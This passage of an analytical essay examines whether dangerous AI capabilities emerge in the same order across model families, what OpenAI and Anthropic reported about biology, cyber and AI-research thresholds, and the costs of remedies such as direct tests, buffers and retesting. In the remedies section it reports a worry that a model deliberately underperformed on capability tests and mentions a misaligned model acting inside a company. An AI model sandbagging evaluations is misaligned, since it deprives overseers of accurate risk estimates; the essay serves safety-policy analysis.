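Pretraining loss can also stay level while capabilities rise. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on the Epoch index, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A developer who used only pretraining loss to judge how close its models were to a dangerous capability would have seen almost no change.

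The order in which capabilities emerge matters for a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

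Comparing models from different companies by loss is harder still because loss also depends on the tokenizer and training data, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Models could therefore reach the same loss limit before a dangerous capability appears at one company and after it appears at another. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

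Companies also speed up at different times. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025 (nostalgebraist, 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread). Between those dates, a gap of the same number of points would have given Anthropic much more time than OpenAI. A company that copied its competitor's testing schedule could have tested too rarely for its own pace.

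### Which inversions do harm

The order in which two capabilities emerge matters to a safety policy for only a few pairs of tasks. No safeguard depends, for example, on whether a model learns to translate before it learns to capitalise. The share of task pairs that are inverted between models, about a fifth in those that Liu and colleagues tested, is therefore a poor measure of risk.

A company that tests for two dangerous capabilities won't miss a warning because they emerge in an unexpected order, but it may prepare for the wrong one. For example, if it expects biological risks first because a competitor's models showed them first, it might spend a year on filters for dangerous biology questions while its own models are learning to attack networks.

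Two precursors of the same danger can also change places safely, provided that at least one of them still emerges early enough.

An inversion does the most harm when the dangerous capability emerges before the precursor that a screening test measures. Family B's developer would have been better off without the exam if a clean result led it to skip a fuller test. If the precursor instead emerges far too early, the screening test produces false alarms. False alarms cost money and delay useful products, and after several of them people may stop taking alarms seriously.

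### What the companies have reported

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported reaching thresholds, or being unable to rule them out, in biology and AI research.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High, from July 2025 | Stronger safeguards, from May 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | Critical, September 2026 | No threshold in its current policy |
| AI research | High, November 2026 | Met, according to its statement to investors, November 2026 |

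Both companies acted on biological risk as a precaution. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI began treating its models as High capability in biology when it launched ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

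AI research came next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra is High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's statement to investors had come a week before the card.

Both companies therefore reported biology before AI research, with about a year and a half between the two reports at each company. Two unrelated orders would match on a single pair of capabilities like this half the time. Cybersecurity can't add to the comparison, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. Google DeepMind's record is hard to compare with either company's, because the early alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off in 2025 doesn't show that Google DeepMind's models became dangerous in cybersecurity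 a year before OpenAI's.

The dates also depend on how cautious a company is. OpenAI took four weeks to go from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra. If one company reports a threshold at "cannot rule out" and another waits for "meets", their orders could differ even if their models were identical. The card describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first externally released model to reach High in self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached it earlier.

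Vague definitions make the comparison even harder. Pistillo cites the criticism that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 risk-management criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and several companies judged risk relative to their competitors. When one company reports reaching a threshold, others may become more willing to report it too, which would make the reported orders more similar than the orders in which the models gained the capabilities.

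### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to test for each danger itself. OpenAI already does some of this. Its GPT-6.2 card has separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. In Mowshowitz's reading, scores fell slightly from the previous model on the High-level tests and rose slightly on balance on the Critical-level tests. These changes may be noise, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. But a company that ran only the easier, High-level tests would have concluded that the model was no closer to the danger.

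Direct tests are slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe, and they come out positive only once the danger exists. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical while staff were already using the model internally, and it paused the work that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. The release was four weeks away, so this was early enough to protect the public from misuse, but it would have been late if the model had already been misaligned and able to act inside the company.

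Calibrating the screening test separately for each family would correct the mistake with Family B. But a company can measure the gap between a precursor and a dangerous capability only after both have emerged in that family. Before then, it has to use the gap measured in another family, which assumes the similarity it wanted to check. It could instead calibrate on milder capabilities, such as breaking into poorly defended practice networks, and hope that the same pattern holds for dangerous ones. This requires more work on every family and is least reliable for new developers with few earlier models.

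Using several precursors for each danger makes it less likely that all of them come too late. If each of three precursors has an independent 10% chance of coming too late, the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. But an unusual training recipe might delay all three at once. If there is a 5% chance of this, the overall risk rises to about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Precursors that depend on different kinds of training data would therefore protect better than three similar exams.

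More precursors also mean more false alarms. If each of the three has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, there is a 49% chance that at least one goes off. The company could require two alarms before it acts, but it would then miss more real dangers.

A wider buffer gives an earlier warning. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Barnett and Thiergart want "conservative red lines" and a commitment to halt development when a model crosses one, at least until the developer can make a better case for safety. They expect companies to then face pressure to find a quick fix or dismiss the test.

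A common buffer meant to protect one unusual family burdens all the others. Suppose the companies in the invented example replace the exam with an easier one that every family passes 12 points sooner. Family B now passes it at 139, so the test at 140 gives 4 points of warning. Family A passes it at 128, and its alert comes at 130, 22 points before the danger. At 14 points a year, Family A's developer has about 19 months of warning instead of the old exam's 10, and may have to pay for safeguards or hold back products for nine months longer.

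Companies could also retest whenever the recipe changes. The step from GPT-4o to o3 would have triggered a retest under a rule that covered new reinforcement learning, but not under one based only on pretraining loss. But recipes change constantly, so a strict rule would require a full set of tests for many minor updates, and outsiders usually can't see the changes. Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving independent auditors the same access to models as the developer has, which would help outsiders see the changes but would mean giving up some secrecy.

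The order in which models learn harmless skills might help companies decide when to retest for dangerous ones. If a new model learned a set of ordinary skills in a different order from its predecessors, this would be an easily measured sign that the gap previously seen between a precursor skill and a dangerous one may no longer apply. Companies would first have to find out how much the order varies between training runs of the same recipe. Nobody seems to have tested whether unusual orders in harmless skills go with unusual orders in dangerous ones.

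### When a rough order is enough

Screening can work even if some pairs of tasks emerge in a different order in different families, but the pair it uses must emerge far enough apart that its order is unlikely to reverse. The table gives the chance that two tasks emerge in the opposite order in a second family, given how far apart they emerge in the first. The distance is in standard deviations of the first family's emergence points, and the calculation assumes that emergence points in both families follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, perhaps after taking logarithms.

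| Distance in the first family | Reversed if ρ = 0.81 | Reversed if ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 15% | 33% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% |

With the higher correlation, a precursor two standard deviations ahead of the dangerous capability would come too late in about one family in 50. That is reliable enough to decide which models to examine first, especially if every suspicious result leads to a direct test. With the lower correlation, which Liu and colleagues found under relative thresholds, the same precursor would come too late in one family in five. The higher correlation is more relevant because safety policies use absolute thresholds, but it may overstate the agreement because models tie on tasks that neither of them learns.

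Testing for a distant precursor also has a drawback, since a model that passes an easy exam may be years away from the dangerous capability. Both correlations come from small tasks and small models. If dangerous capabilities depend more on each company's post-training than those tasks do, the correlation for those capabilities could be lower. A company could reasonably use a shared screening test to decide which models to queue for fuller tests. But it would need evidence from a model's own family before letting a model with an unusual training recipe skip the fuller tests because it failed the screening test.
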